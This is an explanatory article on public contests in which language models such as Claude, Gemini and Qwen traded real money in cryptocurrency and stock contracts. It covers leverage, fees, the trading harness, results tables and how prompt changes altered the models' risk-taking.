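# Language models trading real money in public contests, and what their risk-taking shows

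## Trading terms, the harness and two meanings of restraint

Since October 2025, start-ups and individuals have run public contests in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, trade real money without a person approving the orders. The best known is Alpha Arena, from the start-up Nof1. In its first season, six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency contracts for just over two weeks, and four lost money. Organisers use live markets partly because the usual way to test a trading strategy, trying it on old prices, works badly for language models. A Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out that a current model tested on prices from March 2020 has already learned from its training data how that month turned out.

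Many observers have taken the results as evidence of the models' character. In one later Alpha Arena contest, according to ThinkAdvisor, one model placed 158 trades and another placed 1,418 under the same prompt. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, spoke of "something like an investing 'personality'", according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. This raises the question of whether a model that bets heavily with money would also be careless about limits elsewhere. To answer it, one has to know what the trades consisted of, what the surrounding software allowed, and which kind of restraint is meant.

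### Trading terms

The models in Alpha Arena's first season traded perpetual futures rather than buying coins. They did so on Hyperliquid, an online exchange built around these contracts. A perpetual future has no expiry date and gains or loses value with the price of an asset such as bitcoin. A trader with a long position profits when the price rises, and one with a short position profits when it falls. Because the contract never expires, the exchange uses periodic "funding" payments between the two sides to keep its price near that of the asset. According to the crypto-wallet company OneKey, longs pay shorts when the funding rate is positive, and shorts pay longs when it is negative.

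A losing trade from the contest's first days shows how a short position works. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro took a short position in 0.3 bitcoin at a price of $106,646, as the newsletter report Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid* recounts. The price climbed to $109,049 and Gemini closed the position $750 down. The price move explains $721 of that. The other $29 is what the exchange would charge at the base rate in Hyperliquid's *Fees*: 0.045% of the position's value for an order that executes at once, payable on the way in and again on the way out. (An order that waits for someone else to take it costs 0.015%.)

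Leverage lets a trader hold a position larger than the money behind it. The trader sets aside a deposit, the margin, which Hyperliquid's *Margining* defines as the size of the position times the price, divided by the leverage. At 20x leverage, $1 of margin supports a $20 position, and a 1% price move produces a gain or loss equal to 20% of the margin. The trader may choose any whole-number leverage up to a maximum that depends on the asset.

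Liquidation is when the exchange forcibly closes a position because losses have reduced the margin to a minimum called the maintenance margin. Traders usually try to get out earlier by placing a stop-loss, a standing order to close the position if the price reaches a chosen level. A stop-loss sells at whatever price the market then offers, so in a sudden fall the trader can lose more than planned. A profit target is a similar order that closes the position at a chosen level of profit.

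Drawdown is one of two further measures that describe the whole account. It is the fall from an account's highest value to a later low, and the final result may not show it at all. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3.1 had doubled its $10,000 by 27 October, Protos reported, but finished with a profit of $489, a gain of 5% after a drawdown of nearly half.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns (a measure of how much they vary). An account that earns an average of 0.5% a day above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 5%, the ratio is 0.1. Nof1 showed each model its own Sharpe ratio at every decision to discourage risky behaviour, but this does little to discourage leverage. Doubling every position doubles both the average return above the safe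 rate and the standard deviation, so before costs and liquidations the ratio stays the same while the drawdowns grow.

### One bitcoin trade in figures

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, posted in October 2025 during the first season, gives the full record of one trade by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the morning of 19 October, the account held $10,258.87. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin with 20x leverage at a price of $108,026 per bitcoin. The position was worth about $66,976 (0.62 × $108,026) and required a margin of about $3,349 ($66,976 ÷ 20).

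The 20x figure describes only the margin, which was a third of the account. Measured against all the money Claude had, the exposure was 6.5 times. Both numbers are correct, and they answer different questions: the first fixes how far the price can fall before liquidation, the second how much a given fall hurts the account. The main price levels, before fees, were these:

| Level | Bitcoin price | Distance from entry | Gain or loss | Share of account |
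|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit target | $111,000 | +2.75% | +$1,844 | +18.0% |
| Entry | $108,026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-loss | $106,361 | −1.54% | −$1,032 | −10.1% |
| Liquidation | $103,972 | −3.75% | −$2,513 | −24.5% |

The liquidation price follows from the exchange's rules. At 20x leverage, the margin is 5% of the position. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts the maintenance margin at 1.25% for assets that allow up to 40x leverage, so the price could fall about 3.75% before liquidation. The exchange's exact formula, with the opening fee of about $30 taken out of the margin, gives $103,973, within a dollar of the price in Nof1's record. The match also suggests that Claude's position used "isolated" margin, where only the $3,349 was at risk. Under "cross" margin, the whole account would have served as collateral, and the liquidation price would have been far lower.

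This bet could have lost a tenth of the account on a fairly ordinary day. Its stop-loss was $1,665 below the entry price, and the prompt Claude received listed bitcoin's average range over recent four-hour periods as about $1,146. Claude also already held a position of about $12,387 in another cryptocurrency, XRP, at 8x leverage, which brought the two positions to 7.7 times the account's value. If both had dropped to their stop-losses, the account would have lost about $2,120, a little over a fifth of its value. They might well have dropped together, since Claude's own plan was to abandon the XRP position if bitcoin fell below $105,000.

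Claude chose the position size itself. In its written reasoning, it proposed using 40% of the available cash as margin and estimated the risk at $997. The actual risk at the stop-loss was slightly higher, partly because bitcoin rose by $43.50 between the prompt's quote and the purchase. The rise cost only about $27, but paper trading (simulated money at real prices) leaves out such costs if it fills every order at the quoted price.

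Claude's account sold the bitcoin almost 16 hours later for $68,844 and made a profit of $1,807, according to Empire. The sale brought in $1,866 more than the purchase had cost, and the $59 difference between that and the profit is close to the $61 that two fees at the base rate would total. A 2.8% rise in the price of bitcoin produced a return of 54% on the margin and nearly 18% on the account. The profit is poor evidence that the position size was sensible, because the same decision would have lost $1,032 if the price had first fallen by 1.5%.

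The exchange charges fees on the whole position rather than on the trader's own money, so they take a larger share of the account than their percentages suggest. Opening and closing this trade cost about 0.09% of the position but 0.6% of the account. Ten such round trips at unchanged prices would use up about 6% of the account. In Nof1's early trial runs, trading costs dominated the results because the models took quick, tiny gains that the fees wiped out.

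### What the harness does

A language model produces text, and the software that turns that text into trades is called the harness. A model and its harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results", and adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together. Trading contests therefore test both. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models need a very sophisticated harness "in order to even give them a chance".

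Every two or three minutes, Alpha Arena's first harness sent the model recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators, the state of the account and a fixed set of instructions. The model could open a long position, open a short one, hold, or close. It also had to give a quantity, a leverage figure, a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan. The harness then passed the order to Hyperliquid. The models got no news and no record of their earlier decisions. They could not add to a position or reduce it, so once the bitcoin trade was open, Claude could only hold or close it.

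The exit plan for that trade had three parts: a stop-loss, a profit target and a cancelling condition. Nof1's log lists order numbers for the first two, so both were standing orders at the exchange and would execute regardless of what the model wrote next. Claude left the trade alone at every check until the profit target closed it automatically. Under the cancelling condition, Claude would give up the trade if a momentum index fell back below 40. This had no standing order, so it depended on Claude noticing the fall in a later prompt and answering "close". The XRP position had a similar-looking exit plan, but the log has −1 in place of both order numbers, which probably means that no stop-loss was waiting at the exchange and that Claude had to watch that level too.

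Other harnesses check the model's answer before any money moves. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money. Each call to the model had to end in exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Before submitting a trade, the software parsed the answer and rejected it if it was malformed, named a token outside the permitted list, exceeded the balance or broke a limit on size or price.

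Some of the limits in DX Terminal Pro were instructions in the prompt, while software enforced others. Users could set a "Trade Size" slider, which the harness translated into guidance that the model could depart from. They could also set a maximum trade size, which the software enforced. Finding out whether a model tried to exceed that maximum requires the rejected answers as well as the completed trades. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled successfully, but this figure excludes answers that the checks had already rejected, which they count separately.

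### Prudence, rule adherence and restraint

When people in finance praise restraint, they usually mean caution, such as taking small positions, borrowing little and keeping some cash in reserve. Prudence is a clearer word for this, since the reason for it is financial. In AI safety, the interesting kind of restraint is the narrower one of staying within what is permitted even when a model could break the rules and benefit from it.

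Claude's bitcoin trade is a fair test of its prudence, but not of its restraint in the sense of obeying rules. Risking a tenth of the account on one position may have been unwise, and buying a tenth as much bitcoin would have been more prudent. But Claude broke no rule by using 20x leverage, since Nof1 allowed leverage and the exchange accepted 20x.

Rule adherence means acting within stated plans and limits, and it can come from the model or from the software. If Claude had closed the trade after seeing the momentum index fall below 40, the adherence would have come from the model. Instead, the profit target closed the trade at the exchange, so the adherence came from the software. Adherence can also conflict with prudence. An agent instructed to stay fully invested would breach its instructions if it sold everything because it expected a crash, even though selling might be excellent judgment.

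Suppose an agent's instructions cap leverage at 10x, but the harness will pass on an order at 20x. The agent's only goal is profit, and it is confident that the price will rise. If it stays at 10x, it shows restraint by giving up an expected gain to respect the limit. The same order would be weaker evidence of restraint if any of these conditions were missing. If an agent never uses more than 5x, the cap may not be affecting its leverage. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same agent without the rule and see whether its leverage goes up.

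When the software makes it impossible to break a rule, an agent's compliance is not evidence of restraint or of its absence. In DX Terminal Pro, the operator account that acted for the agents could swap tokens, but it could not withdraw funds, change the users' settings or transfer ownership. The agents withdrew nothing for 21 days because the account's permissions did not allow it. Similarly, a common bad habit among human traders is adding to a losing position in the hope of winning the money back. Alpha Arena's models did not do this in the first season because the harness had no action for it.

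Nof1 gave its models the single goal of maximising profit, and after the early trials it rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions. A very large trade after that change may reflect the model's own tendency to take risks, or it may reflect the instructions.

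## Alpha Arena's first season: six models with $10,000 each

Nof1 wants to build AI for financial markets, and it ran Alpha Arena partly to find out how well existing chatbots trade. Its founder, Jay Azhang, is a computer engineer from New York with a background in finance, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*. Empire reported that the company calls itself the DeepMind of financial research, a reference to the Google lab whose program AlphaZero changed how people play Go.

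Losses by general-purpose models help Nof1's business case. In May 2026 SUI Group, a listed company that holds cryptocurrency, announced that it had co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1. It argued that the contests had "validated Nof1's core thesis" that today's models need specialised training and infrastructure to trade effectively. Nof1 plans to develop such models and offer them to consumers. Anyone can look up the trades on Hyperliquid, but Nof1's commercial interest is a reason to check how difficult the task was. In its October post, Nof1 described the problem as hard but fair. Azhang was more direct after the season, writing, "We also intentionally put the models in a difficult position," according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. He explained that language models handle long series of numbers badly and that these models were given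 only numbers.

Nof1 said it wanted to test whether a language model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance", meaning without special training or worked examples. It wanted to see the models' default habits, such as whether they follow simple risk rules and whether they lean towards caution or risk. It also hoped to move AI research away from exam-style tests, which models can partly memorise. Nof1 did not expect any of the models to do well and warned that early successes might be luck.

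### How the models traded

The season ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025, the dates given in Crypto Craft's *AI models given $10K to compete in first-of-its-kind crypto-trading competition*. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives the start date as 18 October because of the time difference. The minute count in one of Claude's prompts puts the start at about 6:11 p.m. New York time on 17 October, which was already the morning of 18 October in China. Trading stopped at 5 p.m. New York time on 3 November, just under 17 days later.

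The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Newer versions have since replaced all of them, so the results below show only how models traded in late 2025. Sina's Chinese retrospective, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), reports that a newer Grok was already trading in Nof1's next contest, which began on 20 November 2025.

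All six models got the same instructions and data layout, and ran with their makers' default settings. For every model except Qwen3 Max, Nof1 also switched on the highest available level of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Qwen3 Max, which went on to win, therefore competed under slightly different conditions from the others.

The models could trade six coins: bitcoin, ether, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and XRP. For bitcoin, the prompt listed the ten latest prices at three-minute intervals, along with indicators of trend and momentum, and a second set of indicators at four-hour intervals. It also gave the funding rate and the "open interest", which is the number of contracts that traders currently hold. The prompt included no news, so the models could learn of an event only through its effect on these numbers.

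The state of the account followed the market data and included the total return, available cash and Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio would have been hard to read as a warning against risk. Claude's was 0.018 when its account was up 2.6% and 0.026 when it was up 23%.

The prompt also listed each open position with its entry price, exit plan and confidence score, so the models had limited memory. The harness copied the exit plans into every prompt, so on 20 October Claude could see its plans for all three of its open trades. It could not see its closed trades or its past reasoning. After losing money on five hasty trades, a model would see a lower balance in its next prompt but no account of how the loss had happened.

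Each of Claude's logged answers had fields for the coin, action, quantity, leverage, dollars at risk, exit plan, confidence score and justification. When Claude decided to hold its bitcoin, it re-entered the original plan and left the justification blank.

Nearly all the models' decisions must have been to do nothing. Claude's bitcoin trade lasted 15 hours and 44 minutes and included 443 evaluations, or one about every two minutes and eight seconds. At that pace, each model made roughly 11,500 decisions over the season, but Claude made only 38 trades.

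### Why Nof1 used real money and leverage

Nof1 considered simulated trading useful but incomplete. In a real market, orders may execute late or at a worse price, and the trader on the other side may know more. A standing offer to buy is most likely to be filled when better-informed traders expect the price to fall. Nof1 also wanted public attention for tests in realistic settings, and it liked that outsiders could verify the trades on Hyperliquid. Cryptocurrency was also convenient because its market never closes.

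The models had nothing at stake, because the $60,000 belonged to Nof1. The parts of the prompt that Nof1 printed contain no statement that the money was real. Trading real money made the prices and fees real, but there is no particular reason to think the models traded more carefully than they would have with simulated money.

Nof1 said it allowed leverage because traders on Hyperliquid normally use it, it makes gains and losses arrive faster, and it tests whether a model can manage risk. Leverage makes a mistake in position size visible sooner, but it does not provide more evidence about a model's skill at predicting prices. Larger bets increase the gains from good luck as much as those from good judgment, and the models still traded through only 17 days of one market.

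The highest leverage allowed was 20x, according to Sina, half of what Hyperliquid permits for bitcoin. Claude's bitcoin trade and Qwen's large bets on ether and bitcoin all used the full 20x. Both models were willing to use all the leverage on offer, and might have used more without a cap.

### The results

Together, the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,200, a loss of 28%. In the table, the final returns and Qwen's trade count come from Sina, the dollar amounts and the other trade counts from Protos, and the early standings from Empire. A dash means these reports give no figure.

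| Model | Return on 20 October | Final return | Profit or loss | Trades | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +7% | +22.3% | +$2,232 | 43 | $1,654 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +35.5% | +4.9% | +$489 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +23.5% | −30.8% | −$3,081 | 38 | – |
| Grok 4 | +31% | −45.3% | −$4,531 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −33% | −56.7% | −$5,671 | 238 | $1,331 |
| GPT-5 | −28% | −62.7% | −$6,267 | – | – |

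ForkLog, using results that Azhang shared, gives different balances for the four losing accounts. For example, it reports that Claude finished with $5,799, while the loss in the table implies $6,919. It also ranks Gemini ahead of Grok. ForkLog noted that the contest's website showed different numbers. The two winners' balances and GPT-5's last place are the same in both versions.

The ranking depended heavily on when the contest ended. After two and a half days, Grok was second, Claude was third, and Qwen was only a few points ahead of buying and holding bitcoin (+3.5%). ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen $18,014 after nine days. The accounts peaked on 27 October, by which time Qwen had also doubled its money, according to Protos.

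One week later, most of those gains were gone. Qwen won with $12,232, nearly two-fifths below its peak. ForkLog quoted Azhang's closing post, which said Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end". If Nof1 had stopped the contest on the ninth day, DeepSeek would have won with a 120% return.

The accounts were also not six independent tests of skill. On the morning of 20 October, all six models were betting on rising prices, with leverage between 8x and 20x, so a general rise in cryptocurrency prices would have helped them all, regardless of their reasoning. Their bets later diverged. When Bitcoin Magazine reported on the contest a little over a week in, Qwen had a 20x long position in bitcoin and Gemini was short on every coin. Grok had spent most of the contest long on Dogecoin at 10x leverage and was down nearly 20%.

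Sina blames Gemini's result on both frequent trading and wrong guesses about market direction. The fees suggest that the wrong guesses lost more money. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees, under a quarter of its total loss, and would still have lost about $4,300 without them. Qwen paid more in fees than Gemini on less than a fifth as many trades, because the exchange charges by position size. Without fees, Qwen's profit would have been about $3,900 instead of $2,232.

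All six models made money on 25% to 30% of their trades, according to Protos. To profit overall, a trader who wins 25% of the time needs an average gain more than three times the average loss, and one who wins 30% of the time needs a ratio above about 2.3. Qwen picked winners about as often as the models that lost money. Its success came from the size of about a dozen profitable trades, so one or two different outcomes could have changed its final ranking.

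### How the models' trading differed

Nof1 was more interested in how the models traded than in who won. It posted its observations during the season, and many came from trial runs before the launch, so they do not summarize the full 17 days. The next table lists them beside figures from the live season.

| Behaviour | Nof1's observations up to October 2025 | Live season |
|---|---|---|
| Trade frequency | Gemini most active, Grok usually least | Gemini 238 trades, Qwen 43, Claude 38 |
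| Position size | Qwen's largest, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini | Fees imply about $43,000 for Qwen and $6,200 for Gemini |
| Short-selling | Frequent for Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini, very rare for Claude | Gemini short on every coin in late October |
| Holding time | Grok's longest, in pre-launch runs | Grok long on Dogecoin for most of the first week |
| Open positions | One or two for Claude and Qwen, most or all of the six coins for some others | One for Qwen and three for Claude on 20 October |
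| Distance to stop-loss and profit target | Narrowest for Qwen, usually widest for Grok and DeepSeek | Claude's stop-losses 1.5% to 4.9% from entry in three trades |
| Stated confidence | Highest for Qwen, lowest for GPT-5 | Claude between 0.62 and 0.72 in three trades |

The evidence is strongest for the difference in trade frequency. Gemini was the most active model in the trial runs. By 20 October it had made 48 trades and Qwen eight, and it finished the season with more than five times as many as Qwen.

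The difference in position size also seems to have carried over into the season. Qwen paid an average of $38 in fees per trade and Gemini about $5.60. If each trade was a purchase and a sale at Hyperliquid's base rate, Qwen's average position was about $43,000 and Gemini's about $6,200. These are rough estimates, since the positions would be larger if some orders had lower fees, but the sevenfold gap fits Nof1's description.

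How models rank by risk depends on the measure and the hour, so a model with a large, highly leveraged position is not always the one taking the most risk. On 20 October, Empire called Qwen "the most degenerate of all" (crypto slang for a reckless gambler) because its only trade was a 20x bet on ether, worth $42,720, or about four times its account. Five hours earlier, just before its bitcoin trade closed, Claude had three positions worth a total of $91,219, or 7.4 times its account. Qwen had everything on one coin, but Claude would have lost far more from a 1% fall across the market. Claude's exposure then fell sharply when it sold the bitcoin.

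Qwen's narrow stop-losses make the comparison even harder, because a model that makes large trades with narrow stop-losses may risk no more per trade than one that makes small trades with wide stop-losses. For example, a $40,000 position with a stop-loss 1% away and a $10,000 position with a stop-loss 4% away both risk $400, provided that the stop-losses execute near the chosen prices.

Leverage also limits how far a useful stop-loss can be from the entry price. At 20x, the exchange would have liquidated Claude's bitcoin position after a fall of 3.75%, so a stop-loss 5% away would have been useless. Claude's stop-losses on 20 October were closer at higher leverage: 1.5% below the entry price at 20x, 3.7% at 15x and 4.9% at 8x. The three trades were in different coins, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen's narrow stop-losses could also be a result of its high leverage instead of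 a separate habit.

Claude's reluctance to sell short looks like a steady bias, because Nof1 saw it before the launch and Sina describes it in the season too. Gemini's behaviour is harder to interpret, and the model may have no lasting preference for betting on rising or falling prices. Bitcoin Magazine called it "relentlessly bearish", but about a week earlier it had been betting on rising prices like the other five models.

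Across several runs, Nof1 found that the models' stated confidence "appears decoupled from actual trading performance". The most confident model in Nof1's runs came first in the final ranking and the least confident came last, but with only six accounts this could easily be a coincidence. Confidence may still have affected position size, because Nof1's instructions tied the two together. If Qwen reported high confidence about everything, it would have made large trades partly because it was following the prompt.

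### The "investing personality" and Nof1's caveats

After the season, Azhang said the models had shown "consistent biases" throughout, which he compared to a personality. Some evidence supports that reading. The models received the same instructions and market data, so the prompt's wording alone cannot explain why Gemini traded six times as often as Claude. Nof1 also reported that the rankings changed between trial runs while the behavioural patterns stayed the same. If so, the patterns are better evidence about the models than the profits are. But Nof1 had not released the data from those runs when it made this claim, and it promised fuller results only once they met its standard for stable conclusions.

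The models received identical inputs only at the start, because each prompt included the model's own balance and positions. By 20 October, DeepSeek had $13,553 and Gemini had $6,708. A model might well trade differently after losing a third of its money than after gaining a third, so some of what looked like temperament later in the season could have come from good or bad luck in the first few days.

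Nof1 also ran only one account per model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two Gemini accounts given the same prompt could make different trades and end up with different results. Without a second Gemini account, we can't tell whether the gap between Gemini and Claude was larger than the gap between two Gemini accounts would have been. Bitcoin Magazine raised the related objection that the account charts looked much like those of a random process.

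Sina's more basic point is that the experiment cannot show whether a model's habits are its own or a response to the risk rules in its instructions. All six models had the same instructions, so the season shows only how they differed under those instructions. Nof1 published the part of the prompt with the market and account data, but in October it was still undecided about releasing the standing instructions. Its post says the models' only goal was to maximize profit, while Bitcoin Magazine reports that they were told to seek risk-adjusted returns, which would make a 20x bet harder to defend.

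Nof1 itself listed bias from the prompt, small samples and the short trading period among the season's flaws, and it did not want a single run to settle which model trades best. It had found the models highly sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. It also said the harness gave the models little chance to adapt or learn from their mistakes.

Azhang promised that the next season would test several prompts and variations of each model in parallel. By late November 2026, according to Sina, the official Season 2 had still not begun, and Nof1 planned to use it mainly for its own models. Nof1 did vary the instructions in the contest that started on 20 November 2025, where eight models each traded under four sets of conditions.

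## How changes in instructions changed the trading

Before the first season opened, Nof1 ran trials in which small changes to the prompt altered what the models did. Early prompts listed market data with the newest figure first. Nof1 added notes explaining the order, but several models still read the lists as if the oldest figure came first. That mistake makes a rising market look like a falling one. In the prompt for Claude's October bitcoin trade, for example, the listed prices rose by $256 in just under half an hour, and a model that read them backwards would have seen a $256 fall. Switching to oldest-first fixed the error, and Nof1 also stated the order in capital letters in the contest prompt.

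Early prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. The models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes hesitated, until Nof1 defined the terms. Nof1 found the confusion understandable but thought a reliable agent should settle on a clear assumption and carry on. That is debatable, because hesitating may be safer than guessing when an agent is unsure how much money it has.

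According to Sina, Nof1 found that slight rewording of the prompt could sharply change how often a model traded, how large its positions were and whether it preferred to bet on rising or falling prices. Observers had taken these same traits for personality. Nof1 also said that the models' behavioural patterns stayed consistent across its trial runs. Both findings can be true if a new prompt makes every model trade more but leaves Gemini the most active. In that case, the differences between models would reflect something about the models themselves, but how much risk each one took would depend heavily on the wording.

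### The prompt's invitation to take risk

Nof1 made its biggest rewrite of the instructions because the models had traded so often that fees dominated the early results. The new instructions required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger trades, introduced leverage, and tied the size of a position to the model's stated confidence.

Of these changes, leverage did the least to offset fees. The price must move about 0.09% in the model's favour to cover the cost of buying and selling, whether the leverage is 1x or 20x. Leverage only multiplies the gain or loss that remains after fees. Waiting for larger price moves does help to cover them.

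Nof1 had therefore asked for some of the risk-taking that spectators saw in the first season. The models chose their own position sizes, but the prompt favoured large ones. This does not explain why Qwen bet more than Gemini, since both had the same prompt. One possible reason is that some models take such requests more literally than others. A model that follows instructions closely would then seem more willing to take risks than one that partly ignores them.

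### Season 1.5: one contest in four versions

Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, was closer to an experiment because the same models traded under different instructions at the same time. Azhang announced its start on 19 November 2025, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). It officially ended on 3 December. Qwen3 Max, DeepSeek v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 returned from the first season. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced their predecessors, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 joined. The eighth entrant was a "mystery model", which Elon Musk later revealed to be Grok 4.20, from his company xAI.

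The models traded contracts that followed the prices of six technology stocks, including Tesla and Nvidia, and of the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had a separate $10,000 account in each of four versions, which made 32 accounts and $320,000 in total. ForkLog describes the versions as follows:

- New Baseline gave the models market news, more data, a memory and the ability to review and improve their own trading.
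- Monk Mode emphasised preserving capital and managing risk.
- Situational Awareness let the models see their rivals' results and their own rank.
- Max Leverage required high leverage in every trade.

Other accounts differ on whether Max Leverage required high leverage or only allowed it. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, by two Grade 10 students, Lu and Wang, reports that this version forced models to use 20x leverage on the Nasdaq contract and 10x on everything else. Sina describes it as removing the limit on leverage. If the leverage was compulsory, the models' use of it doesn't show whether they would have chosen it, although they could still have limited their risk by taking small positions.

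Sources disagree in a similar way about Monk Mode. Sina mentions mandatory strict stop-losses, while the podcast Limitless describes a change to the prompt. If software imposed the stop-losses, some of the caution in Monk Mode came from the harness rather than the models.

Situational Awareness seems to have changed the models' goal as well as their information. According to Lu and Wang, the aim was to finish first rather than to grow the account over the long term. That gives a model that is behind a reason to gamble, because a safe 2% gain won't close a 30% gap, while the leader has reason to avoid risk. Grok 4.20 did best in this version with 158 trades, against Qwen's 1,418, but Sina cautions that it is impossible to tell from the data whether seeing its rivals' results made Grok trade less.

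Qwen made 1,418 trades in the two-week contest, or about 100 a day, up from 43 trades in 17 days, or about 2.5 a day, in the first season. The prompt, market, data and harness had all changed, so it is unclear which change mattered most. But trading rarely was clearly not a fixed habit of Qwen's.

Claude's tendency to bet on rising prices was more persistent. According to ThinkAdvisor, Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude still tended to go long in the latest run, although it was now trading stocks instead of cryptocurrency.

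Only six of the 32 accounts made money, compared with two of six in the first season. Together, the accounts lost about a third of their original $320,000.

### The same models in New Baseline and Monk Mode

Lu and Wang's school project contains the most detailed comparison of the same models under different instructions. They took each account's profit or loss, average leverage and fees from CoinGlass, a website that displays Hyperliquid accounts. Their figures cover seven of the eight models and run to about 12 December, nine days after the official close. Each pair of figures in the table lists New Baseline first and Monk Mode second.

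| Model | Profit or loss | Average leverage | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 / +$730 | 9.4x / 9.4x | $1,305 / $1,923 |
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 / +$366 | 9.1x / 5.7x | $966 / $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 / −$1,252 | 8.1x / 8.6x | $907 / $529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 / −$1,915 | 8.9x / 8.8x | $2,086 / $364 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 / −$1,094 | 8.4x / 8.8x | $1,876 / $1,067 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 / −$1,045 | 9.2x / 8.5x | $2,114 / $1,830 |
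| Qwen3 Max | −$4,137 / −$679 | 8.6x / 7.1x | $1,299 / $582 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode, where the average loss was 7% instead of 41%. Six of them also paid less in fees. Since the exchange charges fees on the value traded, this suggests that they traded less often, in smaller amounts, or both. Claude's fees fell by 83%, so if the fee rate stayed the same, Claude traded about a sixth as much by value in Monk Mode.

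The seven accounts together paid about $4,000 less in fees in Monk Mode but finished about $23,900 better off, so most of the improvement must have come from smaller or luckier bets. Most of the models' bets lost money during this period, so any instruction to do less was likely to help. In a rising market, the same instruction might have reduced their profits.

Leverage changed much less than the results. The average across the seven models fell from 8.8x to 8.1x, and only Grok 4.20 made a large cut. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used slightly more leverage in Monk Mode than in New Baseline. Lu and Wang treat these averages as the exposure of the whole account, but the figures may reflect the leverage settings of individual positions. If so, a model could have kept its leverage at 9x and still become far more cautious by putting less money into each trade.

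The figures also don't clearly support Azhang's remark that Qwen was comfortable with high leverage in the latest run. Qwen's average leverage was the fifth-highest of the seven models in New Baseline and the second-lowest in Monk Mode. Azhang may have been referring to one of the other two versions, or to the size of Qwen's positions.

For DeepSeek and Grok 4.20, Lu and Wang also give weekly account values, which allow a rough comparison of drawdowns:

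| Date in 2025 | DeepSeek, New Baseline | DeepSeek, Monk Mode | Grok 4.20, New Baseline | Grok 4.20, Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 19 November | $10,291 | $10,661 | $10,409 | $10,006 |
| 26 November | $8,420 | $11,330 | $9,521 | $9,657 |
| 3 December | $7,890 | $11,890 | $11,220 | $9,946 |
| 10 December | $5,880 | $11,790 | $10,314 | $10,582 |
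| Largest drawdown in these values | 42.9% | 0.8% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

Both models had smaller drawdowns in Monk Mode, though weekly values miss any fall that reversed within the week. The effect on profit is less clear for Grok. Its New Baseline account was $1,274 ahead of its Monk Mode account at the official close on 3 December, but $267 behind a week later.

The project's trade counts are harder to use. For 8–12 December, Lu and Wang count about 1,080 DeepSeek trades in New Baseline and 900 in Monk Mode. For Grok 4.20, they count about 200 in New Baseline and 1,005 in Monk Mode between 3 and 12 December, yet they conclude that Monk Mode reduced its trading. They may have counted parts of orders as separate trades. Grok's log for 11 December has six purchases of the Nasdaq contract within about three seconds, all at the same price and some worth less than $50, which looks like a single order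 that the exchange filled in pieces. Other entries contain plain errors, such as a profit of $1,890 listed beside DeepSeek's New Baseline balance, which had fallen to $7,890.

Nof1 ran only one account for each combination of model and version, so even with perfect records, luck could explain differences in results, as it could in the first season. Lu and Wang report that DeepSeek finished about $5,800 better off in Monk Mode, but a few lucky trades could have caused that gap.

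The seven models together give better evidence than DeepSeek alone. It would be surprising for all seven to do better in Monk Mode if the instructions had made no difference. But the models traded the same few contracts in the same weeks, so they could easily have been lucky or unlucky together. The data give much weaker evidence about whether some models respond to such instructions more than others. The data also cannot show which part of Monk Mode mattered, because it combined a different aim with trading thresholds and encouragement to do nothing.

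### Conflicting figures for Grok 4.20

Grok 4.20 had the best results of the season. Sina reported in November 2026 that it returned 12.11% across the four versions and 34.59% in Situational Awareness. If the overall figure is a simple average, Grok made about $4,844 on its $40,000, including $3,459 in Situational Awareness, and gained an average of 4.6% in the other three versions.

Some sources report larger figures. An undated leaderboard on the website Aigazine matches Sina, with $13,459 in the Situational Awareness account. Another undated Aigazine report lists Grok's best account at $16,171, and Limitless reports an end-of-season balance of $16,656 for the Situational Awareness account.

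The reports probably differ because the accounts kept trading after the contest. Lu and Wang's records include trades as late as 12 December, so the reports may give the same account's balance at different times, but none of them gives a calendar date for it. The 34.59% return has the most support because two reports give it, but it is not certain to be the return on 3 December.

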